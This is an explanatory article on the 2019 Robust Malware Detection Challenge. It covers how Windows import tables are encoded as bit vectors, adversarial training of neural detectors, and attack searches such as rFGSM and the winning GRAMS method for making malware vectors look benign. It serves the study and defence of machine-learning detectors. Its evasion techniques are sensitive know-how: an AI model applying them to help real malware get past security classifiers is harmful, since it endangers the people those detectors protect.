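# The 2019 Robust Malware Detection Challenge on Windows import features

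## What was the challenge, and how was it run?

The Robust Malware Detection Challenge was a public competition in 2019 on machine-learning systems that detect malicious software (malware) on Windows. Teams in the defend track trained a neural network to separate malicious programs from benign ones. Teams in the attack track altered the data describing known malicious programs so that such a network would classify them as benign. Neither side saw the other's work beforehand. Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, who had studied the same problem together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), organised the event. A team from Delft University of Technology came first in the attack track and shared first place in the defend track. The fullest account is *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020),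 which the organisers and the Delft team wrote together.

Most earlier research on fooling neural networks concerned images, where an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts and still have a valid photograph. Attackers have less freedom with malware, because the altered program must still run and do its harm. The detectors in the challenge also used yes/no features, which an attacker can only flip or leave unchanged.

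### How a program becomes a row of bits

Windows executables use a standard format called Portable Executable (PE). Most PE files rely on code in separate library files, many of which Microsoft ships with Windows, for tasks such as opening a document or sending data over a network. The functions that a PE file lists for use from these libraries are its imports. The file keeps a record for each library, as Microsoft's *Why does the Windows Portable Executable (PE) format have separate tables* explains, and the record points to a list of the functions the program needs from it. When Windows loads the library, it fills in the functions' memory addresses. The list can be read without running the program, so a detector can examine imports safely and with little computation.

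Imports also help distinguish malware from benign programs. Verwer and colleagues found several imports that are more common in malware and several that are more common in benign programs. A neural network given only imports as input reaches at least 90% accuracy on held-out files.

The organisers took the representation from their own earlier work, which Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, describe. They read each file's imports with LIEF, a software library for parsing executables. The code that their MIT research group published with the paper, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), shows the remaining steps:

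1. For every import, the code joins the library's name, in lower case, to the function's name with a colon. The Windows function that opens files would appear as "kernel32.dll:CreateFileW".
2. It runs through all the malicious and benign files and gives each new pair the next free position in a list. Two libraries that offer functions of the same name therefore occupy two positions.
3. For each file it starts with a row of zeros and writes a 1 at the position of every import the file has.

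The collection contained 22,761 distinct pairs, so each file became an import vector of 22,761 zeros and ones. A 1 means only that the function is in the file's import list. The program may never call it, although Verwer and colleagues often speak of "system calls" or "API calls". The vector includes none of the program's own code and has no position for library functions that no file in the collection imported.

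### Measuring a detector and an attack

The evasion rate is the share of malware vectors, altered or not, that a detector classifies as benign. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it classifies as malicious. A detector can trade one of these errors for the other, so the challenge also used the F1 score, which takes both into account. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware that raises an alarm), with malware as the positive class. Recall is one minus the evasion rate. If a test set holds equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and $e$ is the evasion rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the definition reduces to

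$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-e)}{2-e+f}.$$

In the organisers' 2018 experiments, for example, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network on unaltered files and tested it on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign ones. It missed 8.1% of the malware and raised false alarms on 8.2% of the benign files, which gives an F1 of about 0.92. Their most successful attacks raised the evasion rate to 99.7%, which by the formula lowers F1 to about 0.006. The false-positive rate stayed the same because the attacks did not alter the benign files, so for a single detector, F1 and the evasion rate always rank attacks the same way.

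The evasion rate and F1 score can rank detectors differently. A useless detector that classifies every file as malicious has an evasion rate of zero against every possible attack and an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set. The evasion rate alone therefore could not have decided the defend track, and an F1 in the 0.60s is a poor result.

The balanced test set makes precision higher than it would be in use. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, the 2018 network, with the same error rates, would raise about nine false alarms for every piece of malware it caught. F1 scores from the challenge are good for comparing its entries but are a poor guide to how tolerable a detector would be on an ordinary computer.

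An adversarial example here is a malware vector that someone has altered so that a detector classifies it as benign. Verwer and colleagues also require that the detector classified the original correctly. The evasion rate, as computed in the 2018 code, is the share of all malware vectors in the test that get past the detector, including those it would have missed without any alteration. The 8.1% in the example above is therefore an evasion rate, even though no attacker was involved. An attack's contribution is the evasion rate for altered malware minus the rate for unaltered malware. This difference can be negative if the alterations make the malware easier to detect.

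How much an attacker knows matters as much as the method. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the target network's weights and use them to compute gradients, which show how strongly each of the 22,761 entries pushes the output towards "malicious" or "benign". Many published attacks on malware detectors assume that the attacker cannot look inside the detector but can submit files to it and see the verdicts. In a blind attack, the attacker prepares the altered vectors without seeing or querying the model that will classify them, typically by training a stand-in model and attacking that, in the hope that the result carries over. The organisers recommended this approach to attack teams in the README file of the competition's code repository, ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*. They also told the teams that the task was to evade "adversarially trained models", meaning networks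 shown freshly altered malware throughout their training.

### The addition-only rule

Attackers could only change zeros to ones, which meant they could add imports to a program but not remove them. Verwer and colleagues explain that the competition assumed nobody had the programs' source code, and without it nobody can tell whether removing an import would break the malware. Adding an import that the program never uses should not change its behaviour, but the contest used only feature vectors and did not test this on working files.

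Al-Dujaili and colleagues illustrate the rule with vectors of three bits. Malware with the vector [1,0,0] has one import, which must stay, and two free positions. Its allowed versions are [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. Malware with the vector [0,1,1] has only one free position and so only two allowed versions, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. Each free position doubles the count, and a full-length vector with $n$ imports has

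$$2^{\,22{,}761-n}$$

allowed versions, counting the original. For a program with 100 imports this is a number of 6,822 digits. No attacker can try them all, and no defender can train on them all, so both sides depend on search methods that find the dangerous versions quickly.

The small example also shows a limit on any defence. If a benign program has the vector [1,1,0], an attacker can turn the malware [1,0,0] into exactly that vector. The detector then receives the same input for both and must give the same answer, so it either lets the malware through or raises a false alarm on the benign program. The same problem arises with full-length vectors whenever a benign file has every import of some malicious file and a few more, which is most likely when the malware has few imports. Part of the tension between evasion and false positives therefore comes from the rule and the data, and no training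 method can remove that part.

Research on images normally caps the size of the alteration so that the changed picture looks the same to a person. Al-Dujaili and colleagues define adversarial examples in general as small changes, but their formal set of allowed malware vectors contains every vector that keeps the original's 1s, however many more it adds. Neither the challenge's README nor the 2020 paper states a limit on added bits. Taken literally, the rule allows the all-ones vector as a version of every malware vector, just as [1,1,1] appears in both lists above, so a team could have submitted 3,800 copies of it.

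Attackers were not allowed to modify benign files, because the organisers assumed that the author of a harmless program would not want it flagged as malware. In their 2018 paper, they mention that a malware author might plant altered benign programs in a detector's training data, but they leave this case for future work.

### The event and its data

The challenge ran alongside the first Workshop on Adversarial Learning Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining (AdvML) at KDD 2019. KDD is a large annual data mining conference, which met that year in Anchorage, Alaska, according to the call for another of its workshops, ACM SIGKDD's *LEMINCS19* (2019). AdvML's *call for papers 2019* (2019) invited work on all sorts of adversarial methods, not just those for security, with health care, finance and autonomous vehicles among the example fields. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab sponsored the competition,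 according to the winners' news item, TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly wanted to draw attention to adversarial problems in which the data are discrete and only some changes are legal, and to spread knowledge of malware detection as an example. They also hoped to encourage new algorithms by releasing a ready-made dataset and letting attackers and defenders tune their methods separately before competing against each other. Another MIT group had earlier run two contests, on images of handwritten digits and of everyday objects, that invited attacks on networks the group had built. Verwer and colleagues believe the malware challenge was the first in which outside teams supplied both the attacks and the defenses.

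Few teams entered. The paper gives the number as nine, but it lists four attack entries and five defence entries, and the Delft team's method, GRAMS (Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-bit Search), is in both lists. Nine seems to be the number of entries, which came from at most eight teams. Verwer and colleagues suspect that others stayed away because it was difficult to prepare for an unknown opponent. Every comparison between the submitted methods is based on the twenty pairings of four attacks with five defences.

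The organisers supplied the data on request, as vectors only. No participant received an actual program, which kept live malware out of circulation and also meant that no participant could check whether an altered vector corresponded to a program that runs. Verwer and colleagues describe a dataset of 34,200 files:

| Part of the data | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| For training detectors | 15,200 | 15,200 |
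| For attackers to alter | 3,800 | none |

An F1 score also requires benign test files, which this total excludes. ALFA-group's evaluation instructions refer to a separate holdout set with both benign and malicious files and give 3,800 as the number of files to use.

The 2020 paper does not describe where the programs came from, but they probably came from the organisers' 2018 collection. In their 2018 study, Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files and reserved a fifth of each, or 3,800, for testing. That leaves 15,200 of each, the same as in the challenge's training set, and the vectors in both have 22,761 positions. If the collection is the same, the malware came from VirusShare, an online archive of malware samples, and the benign programs came from download sites.

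The labels in the 2018 collection came from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus products at once. Al-Dujaili and colleagues accepted a file as benign only if none of the products flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did. This reduces labelling mistakes, but it also removes every file that only a minority of products flagged. Those files are presumably the hardest to classify, so an accuracy of 90% on this collection reflects performance on relatively clear cases.

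### What the teams handed in

A defend team submitted a file containing a trained neural network. The organisers excluded other common classifiers, such as decision trees, because research on adversarial machine learning mostly uses neural networks. Teams could design their own network as long as it accepted a vector of the right length and ended in two outputs, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". In the organisers' 2018 code, the larger output decides the verdict. Under such a scheme, a team that wanted fewer false alarms could not ask the organisers to apply a stricter threshold, and had to build its preferred balance between false alarms and missed malware into the network.

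Each attack team submitted one file with its altered versions of the 3,800 malware vectors. The rows had to follow the order given in the README, so that each row would correspond to the same program in every team's file. Because the same file was used against every defence, attackers could not prepare different alterations for different kinds of defence. Each side submitted once, without seeing the other's entries, and defenders could not retrain after seeing an attack.

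### Two descriptions of the scoring

The scoring that the organisers announced in the repository differs from the scoring in the paper they later wrote with the winners.

| | Defend track | Attack track |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by ALFA-group | F1 against the strongest of the organisers' own attacks | Evasion rate on one secret model |
| Reported by Verwer and colleagues | Lowest F1 against the submitted attack files | Lowest evasion rate across the submitted defences |

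The organisers announced that they would load each defender's network, run a set of attack methods directly against it, and score it by its lowest F1. These are white-box attacks, because the methods compute gradients from the network they are attacking. The reported comparison instead tested each network on files that other teams had prepared without seeing it. This is a much milder test, since a network can do very well against four such files and still fail badly once an attacker has its weights. The 2020 paper prints each entry's white-box results next to its blind ones.

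The change has the opposite effect on attackers. To beat one secret model, an attack file needed to suit only that model, so a lucky guess about its design would have helped a good deal. The reported criterion uses each attack's worst result across all the defences, so a single defence that is hard to evade can decide the whole attack track. If one attack gets 40% of its malware past each of four defences but only 1% past the fifth, it loses to an attack that gets 2% past each of the five. Most people would fear the first attack more, and it would have ranked far ahead against a secret model resembling any of the first four defences.

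The two descriptions may overlap more than the table suggests. According to the Delft team's news item, the defences faced both the organisers' holdout malware and the other competitors' altered vectors, which sounds like a mixture of the two schemes. The 2020 paper repeats the phrase about F1 against the "strongest adversaries" in its summary of the rules, then explains that the organisers used each track's entries to evaluate the other's. It does not mention a secret model or explain when or why the scheme changed. An attack team that had read only the README would have prepared for one hidden network trained by the organisers, but faced five networks from rival teams.

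## What attacks and defences did the organisers supply?

The competition repository contained a program for training detectors, several search methods for altering malware vectors, and a network that the organisers had trained without any defence. According to ALFA-group's README, teams could use the search methods for training or for attacking, and could add their own. The design came from SLEIPNIR, a framework that Al-Dujaili and colleagues built for their 2018 study, which trains detectors by solving a saddle-point problem.

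### Training against the worst case

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, where $x$ is an import vector and $y$ is its label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. SLEIPNIR's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0.

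Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the files as they are. SLEIPNIR instead minimises the average loss on the worst version of each file that the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},y)\Big]$$

For a malware vector $x$, the set $S(x)$ contains every vector that keeps all the ones in $x$. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the vector in $S(x)$ that gives the network the highest loss, and the defender solves the minimum outside by finding weights that keep even that loss low.

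Only malware gets this treatment. For a batch of $s$ files, of which the first $r$ are malicious, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{s}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{\bar{x}^{(i)}\in S(x^{(i)})}L(\theta,\bar{x}^{(i)},1)+\sum_{i=r+1}^{s}L(\theta,x^{(i)},0)\Big]$$

The second sum has no maximum, so the benign files stay unchanged. The organisers' assumption that honest authors want no false alarms goes back to *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016).

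The objective cannot be computed exactly because $S(x)$ is far too large to search. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum, the ordinary gradient at the worst version also shows how to change the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues relied on evidence from image classifiers, where training works well even with a rough maximum and a loss that is not perfectly smooth. They had to test by experiment whether this would carry over to vectors of bits.

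### One training step

The search for a bad version of each malware vector is the inner maximiser, and it is the only part of SLEIPNIR that differs from one defence to another. With the settings in ALFA-group's 2018 code, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take eight malicious and eight benign vectors from the training set.
2. Run the inner maximiser on the eight malicious vectors for 50 steps, using the network's current weights.
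3. Replace the eight malicious vectors with the versions that the search returns.
4. Compute the average loss over all sixteen vectors and adjust the weights once to reduce it.

Each weight update changes the network slightly, so the search has to start again for the next batch. In the 2018 experiment, one pass through the training data took 1,425 updates, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues allowed 150 passes. Each update requires about fifty extra gradient computations, so the method is many times slower than ordinary training, and a slow inner maximiser soon becomes impractical.

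Unaltered malware does not disappear from training. Each of the supplied searches returns the original vector if it finds nothing with a higher loss.

### Rounding methods: dFGSM and rFGSM

All the supplied searches use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The derivative $\partial L/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the loss rises as entry $j$ increases. If it is positive, adding the import would probably make the malware look more benign. This isn't certain, because the derivative describes a tiny change and the attacker has to change the entry from 0 to 1.

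The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers developed for images, changes every entry once by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. The multi-step version supplied here repeats this move many times and lets entries take fractional values during the search:

$$x_j \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\tfrac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\big)\Big),\qquad \epsilon=0.02$$

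Clipping keeps each entry between 0 and 1. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to exactly 1, so an entry can just travel the whole distance. Afterwards the method has to turn the fractions back into bits, and there are two versions of this:

- dFGSM uses deterministic rounding. An entry becomes 1 if it has passed 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- rFGSM uses randomised rounding. It draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each entry, so an entry that has reached 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1.

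Both attacks then restore any of the malware's own imports that the search removed, and return either the modified version or the original, whichever has the higher loss.

If an entry's derivative keeps the same sign throughout, the entry ends at 0 or 1 and both rounding rules give the same result. The rules differ only for entries that end between 0 and 1, which are mostly imports whose effect depends on the other imports in the vector. Because the sign function ignores the size of the derivative, the entry for an import with a tiny effect changes as fast as the entry for one with a large effect, so these methods can add thousands of imports at once.

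### Bit gradient ascent

Bit gradient ascent (BGA) never leaves the space of zeros and ones. At each step it flips every entry that satisfies

$$(1-2x_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2$ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The factor $(1-2x_j)$ is 1 for an entry at 0 and −1 for an entry at 1, so the left-hand side always measures the benefit of flipping the entry. The right-hand side is the root mean square of the derivatives. BGA therefore flips the entries whose estimated benefit is at least typical in size, however many there are. It then restores the malware's original ones. After the last step it returns the vector with the highest loss among all those it has visited.

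A made-up detector with three features shows the rule at work. Suppose that the detector computes the score

$$s(x)=-5x_1+2x_2+4x_3+6x_2x_3$$

and calls a file benign if the score is above zero. The first import looks malicious. The other two look benign, especially together. The probability of "benign" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the gradient of the loss is the gradient of $s$ multiplied by that probability. The multiplier is the same on both sides of the BGA rule, so the gradient of $s$ is enough. The malware starts at [1,0,0]:

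| | Vector | Score | Gradient of score | Threshold | Entries to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [1,0,0] | −5 | (−5, 2, 4) | 3.87 | first, third |
| After step 1 | [1,0,1] | −1 | (−5, 8, 4) | 5.92 | second |
| After step 2 | [1,1,1] | 7 | | | |

In step 1, removing the first import would help the attacker by 5 and adding the third would help by 4. Both exceed the threshold, but the rules forbid removals, so BGA puts the first import back and keeps the third. The second import is worth only 2 in step 1, but its value rises to 8 once the third is present, and step 2 adds it. The probability of "benign" rises from 0.7% to 27% after step 1 and to 99.9% after step 2. Al-Dujaili and colleagues draw the same route, third bit and then second, along the edges of a cube.

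### Coordinate ascent and the Grosse baseline

At each step, bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips the entry with the largest value of $(1-2x_j)\,\partial L/\partial x_j$. The code counts the starting vector as the first of its 50 steps, so BCA can add at most 49 imports, barring ties.

BCA can also get stuck, because it ranks the malware's own imports even though it is not allowed to remove them. In the example above, the largest value at the start is 5, for the first import. BCA clears that entry and the addition-only rule restores it. The vector and its gradient are then the same as before, so every later step makes the same choice. This can happen with any file whose most incriminating import has a larger value than any single addition.

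As an outside baseline, the organisers added an attack that Grosse and colleagues had designed for Android malware. The original attack allowed at most 20 additions, all to the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It got 35% to 84% of previously detected malware past the detector, depending on which network was used. It too adds one feature at a time, choosing the absent feature that most increases the network's "benign" output. The organisers' version drops the limit of 20 and runs for the same 50 steps as the other methods.

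Al-Dujaili and colleagues treat this as a different objective from BCA's, because it follows the benign output and not the loss. With two outputs that sum to one, the difference largely vanishes. If $p$ is the probability of "benign", the loss on malware is $-\ln(1-p)$, while the code for the Grosse attack follows $\ln p$. Their derivatives are

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}$$

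For any given vector, BCA and the Grosse attack rank the free positions in the same order. Apart from numerical error when the network is almost certain, they differ only in that the Grosse code leaves existing imports out of its ranking. On the small example, the Grosse code adds the third import, then the second, and succeeds, while BCA never changes the vector.

### What the 2018 experiment found

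Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six networks of the same design, with three hidden layers of 300 units each. One learned from unaltered malware and the other five trained against one attack each. The researchers used three fifths of the 19,000 files in each class for training, a fifth for choosing the final weights and the rest for testing. They then ran every attack directly against every network, so all the results are white-box. The table gives evasion rates in per cent, with each network's false-positive rate in the last column:

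| Trained against | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 8.2 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 9.6 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 11.8 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 8.2 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 9.1 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 4.3 |

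The undefended network classified 91.9% of unaltered test files correctly, but four of the five attacks defeated it almost completely. The fifth, BCA, succeeded only 41.7% of the time. The Grosse attack uses nearly the same search but doesn't get stuck as BCA does, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time, so getting stuck probably accounts for most of the gap.

Training against rFGSM gave by far the best defence. Evasion rates stayed between 5.7% and 7.0% for every attack except the Grosse attack, which reached 35.0%. However, the false-positive rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about 137 more false alarms on the 3,800 benign test files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the altered malware came to resemble benign files, so a network learning to flag it would also flag some benign files. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 91.3%, because the network also caught more of the unaltered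 malware.

By contrast, the network trained against the Grosse attack raised fewer false alarms and missed more malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the attack ignoring the "malicious" output. That explanation is hard to accept because the two outputs sum to one, and the result remains unexplained.

The organisers attribute rFGSM's success to the variety of its training examples. They counted the distinct malware vectors that each network received during training. Compared with ordinary training, the rFGSM network received 4.0 times as many, the BGA network 3.5 times, the dFGSM network 2.6 times and the Grosse network 1.6 times. The BCA network received no more than the undefended one, as expected from a search that often returns its starting point. The count does not fully predict robustness, since the dFGSM network received more distinct vectors than the Grosse network but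 had a worst result of 99.2% evasion, compared with 69.3% for the Grosse network.

Training made 150 passes through the data, so each file could have appeared in up to 150 versions, but under rFGSM it appeared in only about four on average. For most of training, the search must have been returning vectors that the network had already been trained on.

### A defence against one search

Each hardened network did well against the attack it had trained on, with evasion rates between 5.9% and 15.6%. Under the most effective attack on each network, the rates were between 35.0% and 99.5%, so testing only against the training attack would have made all five defences look better than they were. The network trained against coordinate ascent (BCA) had the highest rate, with 7.9% evasion under BCA but 99.5% under rFGSM, almost as much as with no defence.

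The training objective is defined on the worst version of each file, but the procedure trains on whatever version the chosen search finds. A low evasion rate can mean that few evasive versions exist or that the search failed to find them, so the measured rate is only a lower limit on the share of malware that could evade detection.

In *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) show such a failure in the best of these defences, the network trained with rFGSM. They traced an rFGSM attack on this network step by step for one malware sample. The fractional changes raised the loss but were so small that rounding set them back to zero, and the attack ended with the vector it had started from. This suggests that the network resisted rFGSM partly because the attack was weak.

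Verwer and colleagues, who won the challenge, made similar criticisms of the supplied methods. They point out that the loss at a fractional point can be a poor guide to the loss after rounding, and that flipping one bit at a time is slow because a good solution sometimes needs hundreds of flips. In their tests, rFGSM got 8.0% of malware past a network trained against it, while one variant of the search they developed for the contest got 63.6% past the same network.

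Contestants could see most of this in the 2018 table, but attack teams could not use its white-box results to predict how their vectors would perform against a network they had never seen. The kit's default settings did not help either, because they ran dFGSM against the supplied undefended network, while attack teams had to evade hardened ones.

The min-max objective is still in use, and detectors trained with it can still fail against attacks they weren't trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025), a newer search evaded an Android detector trained against rFGSM 99.45% of the time. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) hardened seven kinds of Android detector, first against a greedy attack that always makes the same choices and then, separately, against an attack that learns by trial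 and error. After training against the greedy attack, the greedy attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time on average and the learned attack 62.4%. After training against the learned attack, the greedy attack succeeded 16.3% of the time on average and the learned attack 9.9%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of altered malware that the learned attack produces during training, much as Al-Dujaili and colleagues explained the benefit of randomised rounding eight years earlier.

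## How did the winning attack search for evasive vectors?

The Delft team won the attack track with GRAMS, a search method it wrote to replace the organisers' inner maximisers. According to TU Delft, the four members were Laurens Bliek, Azqa Nadeem, Christian Hammerschmidt and Sicco Verwer. They left the rest of the organisers' training program unchanged, so the team could use GRAMS in both tracks, to produce the altered vectors for the attack file and the altered malware for training the defence.

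GRAMS computes gradients, so it needs the weights of the network it attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) therefore lists it as a white-box attack. The survey also classes it as a feature-space attack, which means that it edits only the vector and not a program. Contestants could not see the opposing networks, so the team had to run GRAMS on networks of its own.

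### Fractions and single flips

Verwer and colleagues designed GRAMS to overcome two weaknesses they saw in the supplied methods: rounding could give misleading results, and flipping one entry at a time was slow. For example, suppose a detector's "benign" score depends on a single import. The score is −1 when the entry is 0, rises to 2 when the entry is 0.5, and falls back to −1 when the entry is 1. A small neural network can easily produce this pattern. A search through fractions will settle near 0.5, where the malware appears to get past the detector. But a program either has the import or lacks it, so the entry must be rounded to 0 or 1, and the detector catches the malware in both cases.

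Rounding still works well on easy targets, such as the organisers' undefended network. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also found the multi-step forms of FGSM the most effective of the four supplied methods against an Android detector. Hardened networks are more difficult to attack this way. Small fractional changes remained a problem after the challenge, and in 2025 Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed a new rounding procedure to deal with them.

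Flipping one feature at a time is slow even when the gradient chooses the flip, as it does in coordinate ascent (BCA) and the Grosse attack. Trying every possible flip, measuring the loss each time and keeping the best would be far slower. With up to 22,761 trials per flip, a solution that needs 300 flips would take up to about 6.8 million network evaluations per malware sample. Testing every combination of several flips would take even longer, since there are 259 million pairs of positions and more than 10^30 sets of eight.

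### The search step by step

GRAMS changes $k$ entries at once and uses the gradient to choose them. It starts from the unaltered malware vector with $k=8$ and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the loss of the current vector and its derivative with respect to every entry.
2. Set the derivative to zero for every import that the malware had originally, so that the search leaves those imports alone.
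3. Take the $k$ entries whose derivatives are largest in absolute size. Move each one up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Compute the loss of the new vector. If it is higher than the best loss so far, keep the new vector and double $k$. Otherwise, discard the new vector and halve $k$.
5. Stop when a step with $k=1$ fails.

For a single file, with $x'$ as the new vector and $x^{*}$ as the best one so far, the rule for the step size is

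$$k_{t+1}=\begin{cases}2k_t & \text{if } L(x')>L(x^{*})\\[2pt] \tfrac12 k_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The derivatives still describe tiny changes, so they can be as misleading here as in the rounding methods. But GRAMS uses them only to pick candidate changes. It accepts a change only after computing the loss of an actual vector of bits, so a bad candidate wastes only one step.

Step 2 also keeps GRAMS from getting stuck at [1,0,0], as BCA did on the three-import detector from the previous section. GRAMS would set the first import's derivative to zero, leaving derivatives of 2 and 4 for the other two. A step with $k=2$ would add both of those imports and raise the "benign" score from −5 to 7.

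Larger steps save a great deal of time when they succeed. The following trace is invented, but it follows the rule exactly:

| Step | $k$ | Does the loss rise? | Entries changed so far, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | yes | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | yes | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | yes | 56 |
| 4 | 64 | no | 56 |
| 5 | 32 | no | 56 |
| 6 | 16 | yes | 72 |
| 7–12 | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | no | 72 |

The first three steps can change 56 entries. Coordinate ascent would need 56 steps to do the same, and the organisers' default settings allow it only 50. Twelve successful steps in a row would be enough to cover all 22,761 positions. Six steps in the trace, half the total, fail and only confirm that no further change helps, but the earlier gains justify them.

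Halving $k$ is useful because imports that each raise the score on their own can lower it together. Suppose a detector gives some malware a score of −3. Import A alone would raise the score to 1 and import B alone to 2, but both together would lower it to −4. The initial derivatives are 4 and 5, so both imports look helpful. A step with $k=2$ adds both and fails. GRAMS then goes back, tries $k=1$ and adds only B, which gets the malware past the detector.

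The totals in the trace are upper limits because GRAMS ranks entries by the absolute size of their derivatives, so the top entries can include some that it can't usefully change. An absent import with a strongly negative derivative ranks high, although adding it would make the malware easier to detect. An import that the search has already added may still have a large positive derivative and rank high again. The published pseudocode adds the sign of the derivative to the entry, which would produce −1 for the absent import and 2 for the one already added, so a working version has to clip or skip such entries. If it clips them and the ranking never changes, the top 32 entries include the earlier 8 and 16, and the first three steps add 32 imports instead of 56.

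Unlike the supplied methods, GRAMS has no preset number of steps. It must stop eventually, because each successful step raises the loss above its previous maximum and there are only finitely many vectors. Verwer and colleagues report that it usually stops quickly. They call the stopping point a local minimum, although the attacker is maximising the loss. It may not be a local maximum either, because the final test tries only the change that the gradient ranks first, and some other single addition might still raise the loss.

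### Eight files with one step size

Adversarial training runs the inner maximiser on batches of eight malware vectors. PyTorch, the software library the organisers' program uses, processes a batch far more efficiently than eight separate vectors. But each vector has its own gradient, so a change that helps one piece of malware evade detection may not help another.

As a compromise, GRAMS searches the whole batch together but records the best version of each vector separately. At the end it returns the eight recorded vectors, which may come from different steps of the search, so the search may never have tried that combination. According to Verwer and colleagues, this approach gave the best solutions in the time available during training.

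Under this compromise, the eight searches share a single $k$, which doubles for all of them if any vector in the batch improves. Suppose seven vectors keep improving as $k$ goes from 8 to 32, while the eighth would benefit only from one particular import. The eighth has to wait until the others run out of large improvements, and any later success among them raises $k$ again.

Verwer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens to the eighth vector in the meantime. They write that GRAMS modifies only the vectors that improve, which would leave the eighth at its starting point. But their pseudocode moves all eight to their new versions whenever one improves, so the eighth could pick up dozens of unhelpful imports before the steps became small enough to improve it. The pseudocode fits better with their remark about combinations that the search never visited. Either way, the separate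 record ensures that no vector ends with a lower loss than it started with. The team acknowledged that these side effects needed further study.

### Random jumps and benign starting points

The team built three versions of the search. The plain one, topk, contains no randomness, so it returns different variants of the same file in different training passes only because the network has changed.

The second version, topk+, tries to escape the point where topk stops. It multiplies each derivative by a fresh random number, which reshuffles the ranking, and then changes between 1 and 20 of the top entries. It repeats these jumps until ten in a row fail to improve any vector in the batch, and then runs topk once more. The team explains this last run by saying that the search has by then moved far enough from the old stopping point. In the pseudocode, however, the last run starts from the best vectors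 on record, so if no jump helped a file, its search restarts from the point where it was stuck. Repeating the whole procedure raised the loss further, but too little to justify the extra time.

The third version, topkr, runs topk from the malware vector, then restarts it ten times from other points and keeps the best result for each file. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had defined their methods so that the search could start from any allowed version of the malware, but they always started from the original and left the effect of the starting point to future work. The Delft team found that arbitrary random starting points gave poor results. This isn't surprising, because setting each free position by a coin toss would give a program more than eleven thousand imports.

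Instead, the team drew its starting points from the statistics of benign software:

1. For each import, calculate the share of benign training files that have it.
2. Create an artificial vector by including each import with that probability, independently of all the others.
3. Repeat until there are 20,000 artificial vectors.
4. Keep those that at least three of five GRAMS-hardened networks classify as benign.

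Only 3,800 vectors (19%) passed. The attack set also has 3,800 malware vectors, but the paper does not connect the two numbers. The other vectors probably failed, even though each import appeared at its normal benign frequency, because real programs import functions in groups. If half of all benign programs import both of two related functions and the other half import neither, drawing each function independently will give one without the other half the time, a combination that no benign program has.

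The networks classified the artificial vectors without any malware's imports added. Under the addition-only rule, a starting point must also contain all the imports of the malware being disguised, and the combination may look malicious again. The search may therefore need to add more imports after a restart, but it starts with some that several hardened networks associate with benign software. Using several networks helps an attacker who doesn't know the target, but topkr does so only when choosing starting points. After each restart, it follows the gradient of a single network.

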